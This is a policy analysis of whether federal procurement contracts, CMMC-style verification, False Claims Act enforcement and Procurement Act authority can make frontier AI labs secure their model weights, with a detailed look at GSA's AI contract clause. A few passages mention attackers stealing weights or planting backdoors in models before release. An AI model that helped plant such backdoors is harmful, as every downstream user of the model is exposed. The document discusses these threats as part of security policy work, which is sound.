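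A lab with a better product than its rivals can still set conditions. Agencies that want Mythos 5.2 must first pass Anthropic's verification program. According to unwire.hk, organizations in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Even so, an agency that needs such a tool has little leverage to demand changes to the lab's security.

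The evidence on reputation is mixed. Anthropic claimed in court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, and it warned in its prospectus that the government's view of the company could affect commercial customers and partners. Yet its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, which made the D.C. Circuit skeptical about the harm. Its revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. Customers may also have thought better of Anthropic because it was punished for refusing to help with surveillance. They would not think better of a lab that was excluded because its model was easy to steal.

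In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. Commerce later lifted the restrictions. No purchasing threat had come close to interrupting Anthropic's sales in this way, but the restrictions came from the government's power to regulate exports, so they are a poor argument for relying on contracts.

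### What refusal showed

Anthropic showed that a leading lab can refuse the Pentagon and keep growing, but its founders are unusually well placed to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the company, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh its stated public purpose against investors' financial interests. A lab whose shareholders could replace its managers might have given in to the Pentagon.

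The Pentagon's leverage did partly work, however. Anthropic says it gave up all but two of its restrictions before the talks broke down. The department seems to have won the terms the company cared less about, and eight other companies agreed to "lawful operational use." OpenAI nonetheless says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI wanted limits similar to Anthropic's but accepted wording that leaves more of the interpretation to the government.

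Labs would probably object less on principle to security terms. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that covers theft of model weights. It also delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January, partly to improve protection of the weights, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A lab willing to do this might accept a contract clause requiring similar security measures.

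A contract clause that requires only what labs already intend to do adds little, though it makes it harder for them to change their minds. The real test of the government's leverage would be a measure that a lab considered too expensive, such as an isolated network that slowed its research for a year. Nobody has tried to impose one through a contract. The Anthropic dispute is weak evidence of how a lab would respond, because managers who would not bargain over helping with mass surveillance may still bargain over a cost.

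The punishment may lead labs that already supply the government to accept stricter security terms, because they now know they could lose much more than one contract by refusing a demand. But it also gives labs that have not yet sold to the government a new reason to stay away. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the best labs respond by avoiding federal work, contracts will cover fewer of the models that most need protection.

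Avoiding Pentagon contracts does not fully protect a lab, because FASCSA lets the government exclude a product that reaches it inside another company's software. The law might even fit security failures better than it fit the Anthropic dispute. A lab so poorly protected that a foreign agent could plant a backdoor in its model seems close to what Congress had in mind. Theft of a model's weights fits less well, because copying them does not change how the government's copy behaves. A designation would remove the lab from federal systems without making the weights safer, and the government would give up its remaining influence as a customer.

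### Labs and models outside the contracts

The simplest gap in procurement-based security rules is that they don't reach a lab with no federal sales. Such a lab could sell a powerful model to consumers and private companies but forbid its use in federal work, so neither a government contract nor a clause passed on by a contractor would bind it. Its weights, if stolen, could be as dangerous as those of any defense supplier. An independent lab with finances like Anthropic's would give up less than 1 percent of its revenue by avoiding federal work.

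Most leading American labs do business with the federal government today. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have defense agreements, and Anthropic still sells to other agencies. Contracts would bind fewer of these labs if a demanding security clause gave them a reason to leave. Foreign labs are already beyond the reach of these contracts. Congress has told the Defense Department not to use DeepSeek's models, but that ban gives DeepSeek no reason to secure them better.

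Procurement contracts may not reach the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A contractor can run the model on its own servers for an agency. The contractor has duties under its contract, but the developer may receive no money and sign nothing. The developer's security still matters before release, when a thief could steal a version that lacks the planned safeguards, or an attacker could plant a backdoor that every later user would download. The contractor can inspect the finished model but has no right to inspect the lab that trained it.

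The government could refuse to buy products built on open models unless the models' developers met a security standard. But a developer that earns nothing from federal use would have little reason to meet the standard, and agencies would lose a cheap product that they can run entirely on their own machines.

A lab that serves agencies from a separate environment, as Anthropic does with Mythos in AWS GovCloud, can leave its training cluster outside the contract. A narrowly written clause would not require Anthropic to protect that cluster, though nothing suggests that the cluster is unprotected.

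Securing the government's copy of a model can do little to reduce the overall risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the government environment and a 10 percent chance of stealing them from the training cluster, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9 percent. Halving the risk in the government environment lowers the total to about 10.5 percent, while halving it at the cluster lowers the total to just under 6 percent. In this example, the government would protect outsiders far more by using its leverage to secure the cluster, even though its own data never goes there.

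Models that a lab keeps for internal use are the hardest for procurement contracts to cover. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research until June and sells it to the Defense Department in July. Section 1513 covers only AI that the department acquires, so it would not protect the model from a thief who copied the weights in March. Its protection would begin in July at the earliest, or never if the lab decided not to sell.

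Labs have strong commercial reasons to use their best models internally. Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and thezvi describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan. A model that researchers and automated systems use constantly also needs more points of access than one kept in storage until release, so an insider has more chances to copy it.

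A contract could close this gap by covering every model that a supplier develops above a set level of capability, whether or not the government buys it. S. 5601 takes a step toward this for large defense suppliers, but it requires only reports. To comply with a clause that required actual protection, the lab would have to rebuild its most important research systems in return for contracts worth a fraction of 1 percent of its revenue.

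## Whether security promised in a contract is delivered

A lab that accepts a security clause may still fail to do what the clause requires. The closest precedent is the Defense Department's effort, begun in 2013, to make its suppliers protect sensitive information. For years suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance, and government auditors found basic gaps in their security. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check suppliers' compliance, then suspended outside assessments in July 2026. By that summer fewer than 3 percent of the companies expected to need an assessment had passed one.

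### Suppliers that checked themselves

The main safeguarding clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 controls for systems that hold controlled unclassified information. By bidding, a company represented that it would meet the standard. The clause did not require anyone to inspect the company before it won a contract.

In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* that contractors had not consistently implemented the required controls. The gaps included weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication. RAND expects multifactor authentication even at SL1, the level of its scale meant to stop amateurs. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the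 whole industry, but all of these contractors had been required to comply.

In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to post a score in a government database. A company that has implemented every control scores 110, and one that has implemented almost none can score as low as −203. The scores let officials compare companies, but most companies still calculated their own.

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC assessors, says that despite the threat of the False Claims Act, contractors misreported their compliance and self-assessment has "proven to be a failed methodology". The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment because its work depends on it.

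The Cyber AB is more persuasive about its own experience. It had to meet the same standard, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance.

The same conflict would arise at a frontier lab. An engineer who discovers that too many colleagues can copy the model weights would have to tell executives who may be about to release a product. But a lab has a reason to assess its security honestly that many defense suppliers lack, because the weights are its own most valuable property. A machine shop, for example, guards drawings that belong to the government. The defense record therefore probably overstates how badly labs would neglect their weights, but it is a better guide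 to how accurately they would report to a customer that could not inspect their security.

### The three CMMC levels

CMMC was meant to replace trust with checking, but it took years to reach contracts. The department introduced it in 2020 with five levels. The Biden administration reviewed it in 2021, cut the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Federal Register (2025) notices show that the department proposed the program rule in December 2023 and made it effective in December 2024. The separate rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025.

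The law firm Holland & Knight explains who checks each level. The last column shows what changed when the department suspended the program's second phase.

| Level | Information the company handles | Who checks | How long the result lasts | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information (non-public information from government work) | The company itself | One year | Still required |
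| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The company itself or an accredited outside assessor, as the contract specifies | Three years, with a yearly affirmation by a senior official | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Information in the most sensitive programs | The Defense Department's own assessment center | Three years, with a yearly affirmation | Suspended |

A company can win a contract at Level 2 or 3 with a "conditional" status and take up to 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. Prime contractors must confirm that their subcontractors have the right status but cannot look it up in the government's database. Holland & Knight says a subcontractor may have to send a screenshot instead.

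CMMC also exempts contracts that are only for commercially available off-the-shelf items. A lab might claim this exemption if it sold the department the same product it sells to everyone, but its claim would be weaker if it built a special version for classified work.

### The suspension of outside assessments

The second phase of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was due to begin on November 10, 2026, and would have made outside assessment a regular condition of contracts involving controlled unclassified information. The department suspended it on July 13. Contracting officers also had to remove existing requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from solicitations. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* reports that they were to remove these requirements from signed contracts before the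 next option period or at the next routine modification.

Contractors have the same duty to protect the information as before. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* keep self-assessment and "select Government-led assessments", so most contractors are again the only ones checking their own security.

Few companies had passed an outside assessment by August 2026. In February, 896 held a final CMMC Level 2 certificate and 36 held a conditional one, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. In August the Cyber AB put the total at about 2,000. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* puts the number of companies that need a certificate at 76,598, while a vendor's press release on Business Wire puts it at 118,000. The share of those companies that were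 certified in August was therefore about 2.6 percent by the first estimate and 1.7 percent by the second.

These percentages mean that nearly nine years after the deadline for the 110 controls, the department had no independent confirmation of compliance for most of its suppliers. Those suppliers may still have been secure, and the program was not necessarily behind, since most contracts did not yet require a certificate. *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*, which the compliance vendor Summit 7 wrote before the pause, predicted 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the department had forecast.

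Officials justified the pause mainly by the cost of compliance, which the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated could reach about $593,800 per certification for a small firm. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a House hearing on November 18 that he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs needed to pass.

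Much of this cost is for the security itself. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fixing weaknesses can cost more than the assessment. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 industry responses, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also mentioned the assessors' fees. A company that already met the standard would have faced fewer of these costs, so the complaints are indirect evidence that many suppliers had not done what their contracts required.

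The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, because the Pentagon was asking companies about a requirement they have to pay for. Davies also criticized CMMC for assessing companies at a single point in time. That criticism has merit, because a company can pass an assessment in March and connect an unprotected server in April.

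The program's future is unclear. Under its founding memo, the reform task force must replace "prohibitive, third-party compliance models", according to Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force has since listed several short- and medium-term steps, including a possible restart of the second phase in a narrower form. The department had approved none of them by late October. Civilian agencies may be moving the other way. A rule proposed in June would let them require outside verification from their own contractors, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

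### What the CMMC record means for labs

Congress told the department to draw on CMMC when it writes the AI security standards under section 1513, so the pause affects labs directly. But the main reason for the pause, the cost of certification, hardly applies to them, because an assessor's fee would not keep any frontier lab out of the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning enough revenue to cover the SBA's estimate for a certification in about five minutes. The measures that RAND recommends for model weights would cost far more than CMMC.

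The small number of labs also makes checking easier. The department could send its own inspectors each year to all eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 to put AI on classified networks. The Cyber AB argues that the department could never build an inspection force large enough for the whole defense industry, and that is probably true for 76,598 companies. Inspectors sent to the labs would need to learn how labs train and serve models, since an expert in NIST SP 800-171 may never have seen a training cluster.

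Using private assessors would be riskier. The Cyber AB counts more than 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors who invested in CMMC because the department asked them to. It had no advance notice of the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, and warns that the assessors could not survive another long delay. A firm that trained people to inspect AI labs would have few possible clients and would face the same risk of a sudden policy change.

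Waivers are a particular danger when so few companies supply frontier AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that frequent waivers of requirements under CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, could undermine the program's purpose of verifying compliance. The department would find it much harder to refuse a waiver to a lab whose model its commanders relied on than to a machine shop.

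### How a false certification becomes a fraud case

Without regular inspections, the False Claims Act is the main reason for a contractor to report honestly. The Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative uses the act against contractors who misstate their security, as Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* explains.

A case usually starts with a contract's security clause, a false statement that the company complied with it, and an invoice. The statement may be a score in the department's database or the yearly affirmation by a senior official. The government has to show that the statement mattered to payment and that the company knew it was false. Under the act, "knew" includes deliberately ignoring or recklessly disregarding the truth. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* stresses that liability comes from the false certification, whether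 or not a breach follows.

According to the Justice Department, MORSE Corp, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSE that the true score was −142. MORSE did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It settled in 2025 for $4.6 million.

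Two other settlements from 2025 involved research and development systems, which are closer to what an AI lab has to protect. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 after the government alleged that it had submitted a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million over claims that Raytheon had not applied required controls to an internal development system.

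Employees often expose these failures. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, for example, brought the case against the university. A whistleblower files a complaint under seal, the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case, and a successful whistleblower receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This partly solves the problem that a customer cannot see how a lab guards its servers, because the lab's engineers can. But it depends on the contract's security clause, because an engineer who knows that the weights are badly protected has no case unless the company made the government a false promise about them.

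These settlements are tiny relative to a frontier lab's revenue. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would take in the amount of the MORSE settlement in about 36 minutes and the total of all three in less than two hours. A larger defense contract could produce a larger penalty, because damages are based on the government's loss. If a court counted the full value of a fully paid $200 million agreement as a loss, treble damages would be $600 million, or a little over three days of Anthropic's revenue. That is an extreme case, since the government would normally have received a working product for at least part of its money.

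GSA arranged some licenses at $1 or less per agency. If a lab lied about its security under one of these licenses, the government could recover very little under the False Claims Act. Triple damages on a $1 license would be $3, and although the act adds a fixed penalty for each false claim, a lab that sends few invoices makes few claims.

The penalties also do not reflect the harm that a theft could cause. No reliable estimate exists of the damage from stolen model weights, but the theft of a cyber weapon gives some idea of the scale. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread partly through a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, over 2,000 times what MORSE paid. Most of the victims had no contract with the agency, and a False Claims Act case would not have compensated them.

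Enforcement has also slowed. Summit 7 said in June that no cybersecurity settlement under the False Claims Act had appeared in 2026, although people in the industry spoke of more than 100 pending cases. It suggested that Justice Department staff cuts were partly to blame. Lawyers nonetheless expect the CMMC pause to increase contractors' legal risk. Mondaq's *The CMMC Pause, Supply Chain Chokepoints, And The Escalating False Claims Act* argues that a false score matters more now that the Defense Department relies on self-reported ones.

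A lab might care more about the publicity than the payment, because banks, hospitals and other customers who send it confidential data would worry if it were found to have lied about security. That threat is hard to measure and is weakest for a lab with no close rival.

### The software attestation

Even a company that delivers the required security may maintain it only as long as the requirement lasts. In September 2022, following an executive order by President Biden, OMB issued memo M-22-18, which required agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed NIST's secure development practices. RAND's benchmark includes the same NIST framework at SL2.

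The requirement was slow to start. OMB extended the deadlines in a second memo, M-23-16, in June 2023, and the government did not publish the standard form until March 2024. Agencies were to collect forms for the most critical software by June 2024 and for other software by September.

In January 2026 OMB withdrew both memos in a third, M-26-05. OMB criticized the old process as burdensome and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. The government-wide rule had lasted a little over three years and ended less than two years after the first forms were due.

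If a White House memo created an AI security clause, another memo could remove it. A class deviation would be almost as easy to withdraw. Section 1513 is harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it, though a later Defense Secretary could weaken the requirements made under it. The attestation is weak evidence of whether companies wrote safer software, because the form recorded only what producers claimed.

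### Executive Order 11246

An executive order can also last for decades. President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take active steps, known as affirmative action, to recruit and promote workers from groups that employers had excluded. Presidents of both parties kept it in force for more than 59 years. President Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025, the day after he returned to office, and gave contractors 90 days to wind down their compliance.

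Trump's order then used contracts for nearly the opposite purpose, requiring agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programs that violated anti-discrimination law, and to treat that certification as material under the False Claims Act. A company that had built a compliance department for the earlier policy now had to check its programs against the new one.

Much of the ban on discrimination survived the end of Johnson's order, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to most employers whether or not they sell to the government. The duty to take affirmative action went further than that act, and most of the part based on the order ended with it. No general statute requires labs to secure model weights. If a president withdrew the contract terms, a lab would be left with only its own policies and whatever its other customers or state laws required.

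Johnson's order lasted 59 years, partly because it had an enforcement office, organized supporters and contractors who had grown used to it. An AI clause would start with none of these, so it might not last as long, but the order shows that a contract rule can outlive the administration that wrote it.

### Whether conduct outlasts the contract

The order also produced the best evidence on what companies do once a contract stops binding them. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller used larger private employers' yearly reports on the racial make-up of their workforces. Employers file these whether or not they hold federal contracts, so he could follow a workplace before, during and after its time under the order.

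Miller compared workplaces that came under the rules at different times. In the five years after a workplace became subject to them, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the employer stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes this partly to better hiring methods. Employers had learned to judge a wider range of applicants, and they could keep doing so without a contract.

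This finding is encouraging for supporters of contracts, because it suggests a temporary rule can change a company permanently. But the average effect was modest, and the order still covered other employers throughout the period. Some companies that left may also have expected to bid again. The study therefore does not show what happens when a president cancels the rule for everyone.

Better hiring methods can pay for themselves, but security costs money every year. CSIS lists recurring costs for licenses, monitoring, software updates and specialist staff, and the Cyber AB found that staying compliant took constant work after it passed its assessment. A lab no longer bound by a security clause could save money immediately by cutting these activities, and outsiders might not notice until after a theft.

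The CMMC pause offers a small test of whether contractors deliver the security they promise. Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defense contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent were still working toward certification or already had an outside certificate, while 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed their efforts. About 20 percent had stopped spending on certification, but most reported no change in their wider cybersecurity budgets.

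Redspin has a commercial reason to publish such figures, and its respondents may care more about certification than the average supplier. Many probably also expect the requirement to return. Private customers may still be pressing suppliers to meet it, since only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. A frontier lab that sells directly to the government has no prime contractor above it to apply this pressure, though a large bank or cloud company could demand similar assurances.

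After its contract ended, a lab would be more likely to keep some protections than others. It would already have paid for hardware limits on how fast data can leave its servers, and it might leave them in place if they did not interfere with its work. Vetting and monitoring employees would cost money for as long as they continued. The lab may be most likely to give up an isolated network, because reconnecting it could speed up research the same week.

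## Whether contract rules are lawful, public and debated

An agency can lawfully require a lab to secure the AI system the agency is buying. Its authority is less certain when it tells the lab how to secure other models, because appeals courts disagree about how far the President can use purchasing to change what contractors do outside their government contracts. An act of Congress removes most of that doubt. Contract terms vary widely in how much of their drafting the public sees. GSA took comments on two drafts of its AI clause, while OpenAI and the Defense Department negotiated their terms in private over a few days.

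### The "economy and efficiency" test

Most presidential orders about contractors rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying. The act lets the President prescribe the policies he considers necessary to carry it out, but leaves unclear whether those policies may also serve other aims.

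President Jimmy Carter tested this in November 1978, six weeks before the House of Commons condemned Britain's pay sanctions. He set voluntary limits on wages and prices for the whole economy, including a 7 percent ceiling on yearly wage rises. Companies that wanted federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they complied. Officials expected the rule to cover about $50 billion of purchases, or 65 to 70 percent of procurement spending.

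Labor unions challenged the program in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), but six of the D.C. Circuit's nine judges upheld it. The majority required a "sufficiently close nexus" between a presidential order and economy or efficiency in buying. They reasoned that contractors that held down their prices would charge the government less, and that if most companies complied, inflation would also slow, making the government's later purchases cheaper. The majority did not regard the limits as compulsory, because "no one has a right to a Government contract". It added that its decision "does not write a blank check" for the President.

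The argument about inflation is hard to limit, since almost anything that helps the economy eventually saves the government money. *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service survey, reports that later courts sometimes accepted an "attenuated link" to savings. It also reports that about 22 percent of American workers had employers subject to such orders. Some commentators feared that presidents could regulate much of the economy this way.

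### Purchasing rules that conflict with a statute

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of federal labor law from selling to the state for three years. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court treated the refusal to buy as regulation because it punished companies for conduct that Congress had assigned a federal board to police.

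The same reasoning can limit a president. In March 1995 Bill Clinton barred agencies from awarding contracts over $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced striking workers. He argued in the order that such replacements prolonged strikes and deprived contractors of experienced staff, which made their work for the government worse. A Senate bill introduced in 1993 to outlaw the practice for all employers had failed. In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. In a later ruling published by FindLaw, the court noted that the government had conceded that a procurement order could not conflict with a prohibition in another statute.

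The D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about workers' right not to join a union. It explained that labor law can override a federal purchasing condition that is "regulatory rather than proprietary", meaning one that governs the company instead of protecting the government's interests as a buyer.

These cases would be hard to use against an AI security clause today, because no federal statute gives a lab the right to guard its model weights poorly. They would matter more if Congress passed a security law and made it exclusive, because a state that then set stricter terms for its own AI suppliers could face the argument that defeated Wisconsin.

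### The vaccine and minimum wage rulings

In 1995 the Department of Justice wrote that every court to consider the question had found the President's authority under the Procurement Act to be broad. Courts were no longer unanimous after President Biden ordered agencies in September 2021 to require COVID-19 safety measures from contractors, including employee vaccination.

The Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) held that the vaccine mandate was probably unlawful. The court read the act as letting the President direct how officials use powers that specific provisions already give them, but not order them to go further just because the result would be useful. The Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) reached the same result, holding, as Morrison Foerster (2023) reported, that the act does not authorize a rule that "simply makes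 contractors more efficient". That reading is much narrower than the test in *Kahn*, under which more efficient contractors would have been a good reason for the rule.

Both were preliminary rulings about who would probably win. Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court had considered it.

The courts then split over Biden's order for a $15 minimum wage on federal contracts. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it that November, holding that the act's statement of purpose does not by itself give the President any power, according to Dorsey (2024). The court also faulted the Labor Department's rules for carrying out the order because the department had not considered other wage levels, as Wiley explained in *Ninth Circuit Panel Rejects EO 14026 Contractor Minimum Wage* (2024). In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which had earlier ruled against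 the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage order. President Trump revoked it the following month.

The Supreme Court has never decided how much power over contracts the act gives the President, as noted in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A challenge to an AI clause could therefore turn out differently depending on where a lab sued. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. If that court kept to its 2024 reasoning, a presidential order on AI security would be more likely to fail there than in Washington.

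### Two security clauses

Suppose a contract clause requires a lab to protect the model it supplies to an agency and the servers that run it. Suppose a second clause requires the lab to protect every frontier model it develops, including those it never sells, and to vet everyone who has access to them.

The clause covering the purchased system should survive any of these rulings. Agencies have statutory authority to buy goods and services, and GSA's administrator has authority to write purchasing rules. Security is part of the purchased system's quality, as reliability is part of an engine's.

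The clause covering the whole lab is harder to justify. The government could borrow the inflation argument from *Kahn* and say that if criminals stole any frontier model, they might use it to attack federal networks, and agencies would have to spend more on defense. The judges who decided *Kahn* might have accepted this. The Eleventh Circuit would probably ask which provision of the Procurement Act lets officials set security rules for products they are not buying, and there is no obvious answer.

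Competition law is another obstacle, because it allows restrictive conditions in a solicitation only to the extent that the agency needs them or a law authorizes them. A lab could file a protest before the award and argue that an agency buying a chatbot does not need to control an unreleased research model. If only one or two labs could afford the measures, the agency would also have to explain how it was still seeking full and open competition.

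The original weights of a purchased model fall between these cases. They may sit on a training cluster that no agency uses, but a thief who copied them could study the same model that the government relies on. An agency therefore has a direct interest, as a buyer, in protecting every copy. It could probably extend its clause to the training cluster if it explained this connection, but would have more trouble extending it to the lab's other models.

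Free speech law adds a narrower limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight HIV/AIDS. The Court held that the government can decide which activities to fund but cannot use the money to control what a group says outside the funded program.

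Most security measures regulate conduct, so this ruling would rarely apply to them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although courts have not settled how it applies to software. A clause requiring a lab to secure its weights should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge. A clause that stopped the lab's researchers from publishing methods they had developed without federal money would be much easier to challenge, even though those methods can be as valuable to a rival as the weights.

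### When Congress orders the clause

The Eleventh Circuit did not doubt that Congress could make vaccination a condition of federal contracts, but asked whether it had done so. In Section 1513, Congress did call for security conditions in contracts for the AI that the Defense Department acquires. A president or department has the strongest legal position when acting on an instruction from Congress, under a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

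Section 1513 covers model weights, so it supports a clause protecting every copy of a purchased model, including the originals. It also weakens the objection that the clause restricts competition more than necessary. It does not support a clause covering models the department has never acquired. For those models, the Secretary of Defense would need other authority and would face the doubts described above. Congress could remove those doubts by extending the definition to all frontier models that a defense supplier develops.

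A statute cannot cure a free speech problem, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a condition that Congress had enacted.

### The duty to consult

When a federal agency makes a rule for the public, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a proposal, accept comments and explain its final decision. The act exempts matters relating to public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, and separately exempts military functions. An agency could therefore impose costly security terms on labs by contract without following the procedure a similar regulation would require.

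A separate procurement statute partly fills this gap. It requires an agency to publish a new procurement policy or regulation in the Federal Register for comment if the rule would significantly affect contractors' costs or have a significant effect outside the agency. The rule ordinarily cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. In urgent and compelling circumstances, the agency can skip the wait, but the rule is then temporary and the agency must still invite comments.

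It is less clear how this duty applies to class deviations. A deviation that imposes heavy costs on a whole industry closely resembles the policies the statute covers. If an agency could avoid the duty by calling its policy a deviation, the duty would have little effect. This uncertainty does not extend to terms negotiated with one company for one agreement, because the agency is not making a general rule.

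Consultation may take longer than security allows. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking could be too slow to keep up with AI. An agency could reasonably respond to an urgent threat by issuing a temporary clause and taking comments afterward, as long as it completed the comment process.

Even with full consultation, the law favors companies that think a clause is too strict. They can challenge it in court, as the D.C. Circuit allowed in *Reich*. People who think a clause is too weak, or that an agency is failing to enforce it, have far fewer legal options. In the 1960s, two employees sued contractors for violating the anti-discrimination terms of their federal contracts. Federal appeals courts dismissed both cases, although the terms existed to protect workers like them.

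### How GSA's clause changed

GSA's clause for language models shows what consultation can achieve without a formal rulemaking. On March 6, 2026, GSA published a first draft through the process it uses to update its catalogue of standing contracts. It gave companies two weeks to comment, through a web page or by email, and planned to add the clause to those contracts as early as that month, according to Mondaq (2026).

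GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) banned any AI component made or controlled by a non-American entity. It gave the government a license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the company's policies. GSA proposed it a week after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic over a similar demand.

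Companies objected to the draft, and GSA did not adopt it. GSA published a second version in the Federal Register on June 17. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), allowed nearly seven weeks for comments and announced listening sessions. One, held at George Washington University's law school in July, was open to the public. GSA issued the final text as a class deviation on September 28, and it took effect three weeks later. Formal rulemaking remains a separate process, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

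The table shows the main things GSA removed in each round. It is based on the two drafts, Mondaq (2026), and Mondaq's later comparison with the final text.

| Subject | Removed in June | Removed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Every contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model handles government data only incidentally |
| Suppliers | The ban on all foreign AI components | Four companion clauses for different kinds of subcontractor |
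| The government's rights | The license for any lawful purpose | Ownership of general improvements that reveal no government data |
| Political bias | The reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Detailed rules on neutrality |

Many of these changes made the clause more workable. A ban on every foreign component could have excluded products containing a single piece of foreign open-source software. In June, GSA also added that contractors need not hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets, which avoids creating another copy for someone to steal.

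One change probably made the clause worse for weight security. The March draft required a contractor or AI provider to report any confirmed or suspected "incident", using a definition from federal cybersecurity law that includes unauthorized threats to an information system. Read literally, this could have covered the theft of weights from a lab's own training cluster, although a lab might have argued that it meant only systems used for the contract. The June draft still covered any incident affecting companies that handled government data. The September text narrowed this to incidents that may affect government data. Contractors had fairly complained that they might have to report events unrelated to their federal work, but GSA responded by dropping the wording under which the government was most likely to learn of a theft.

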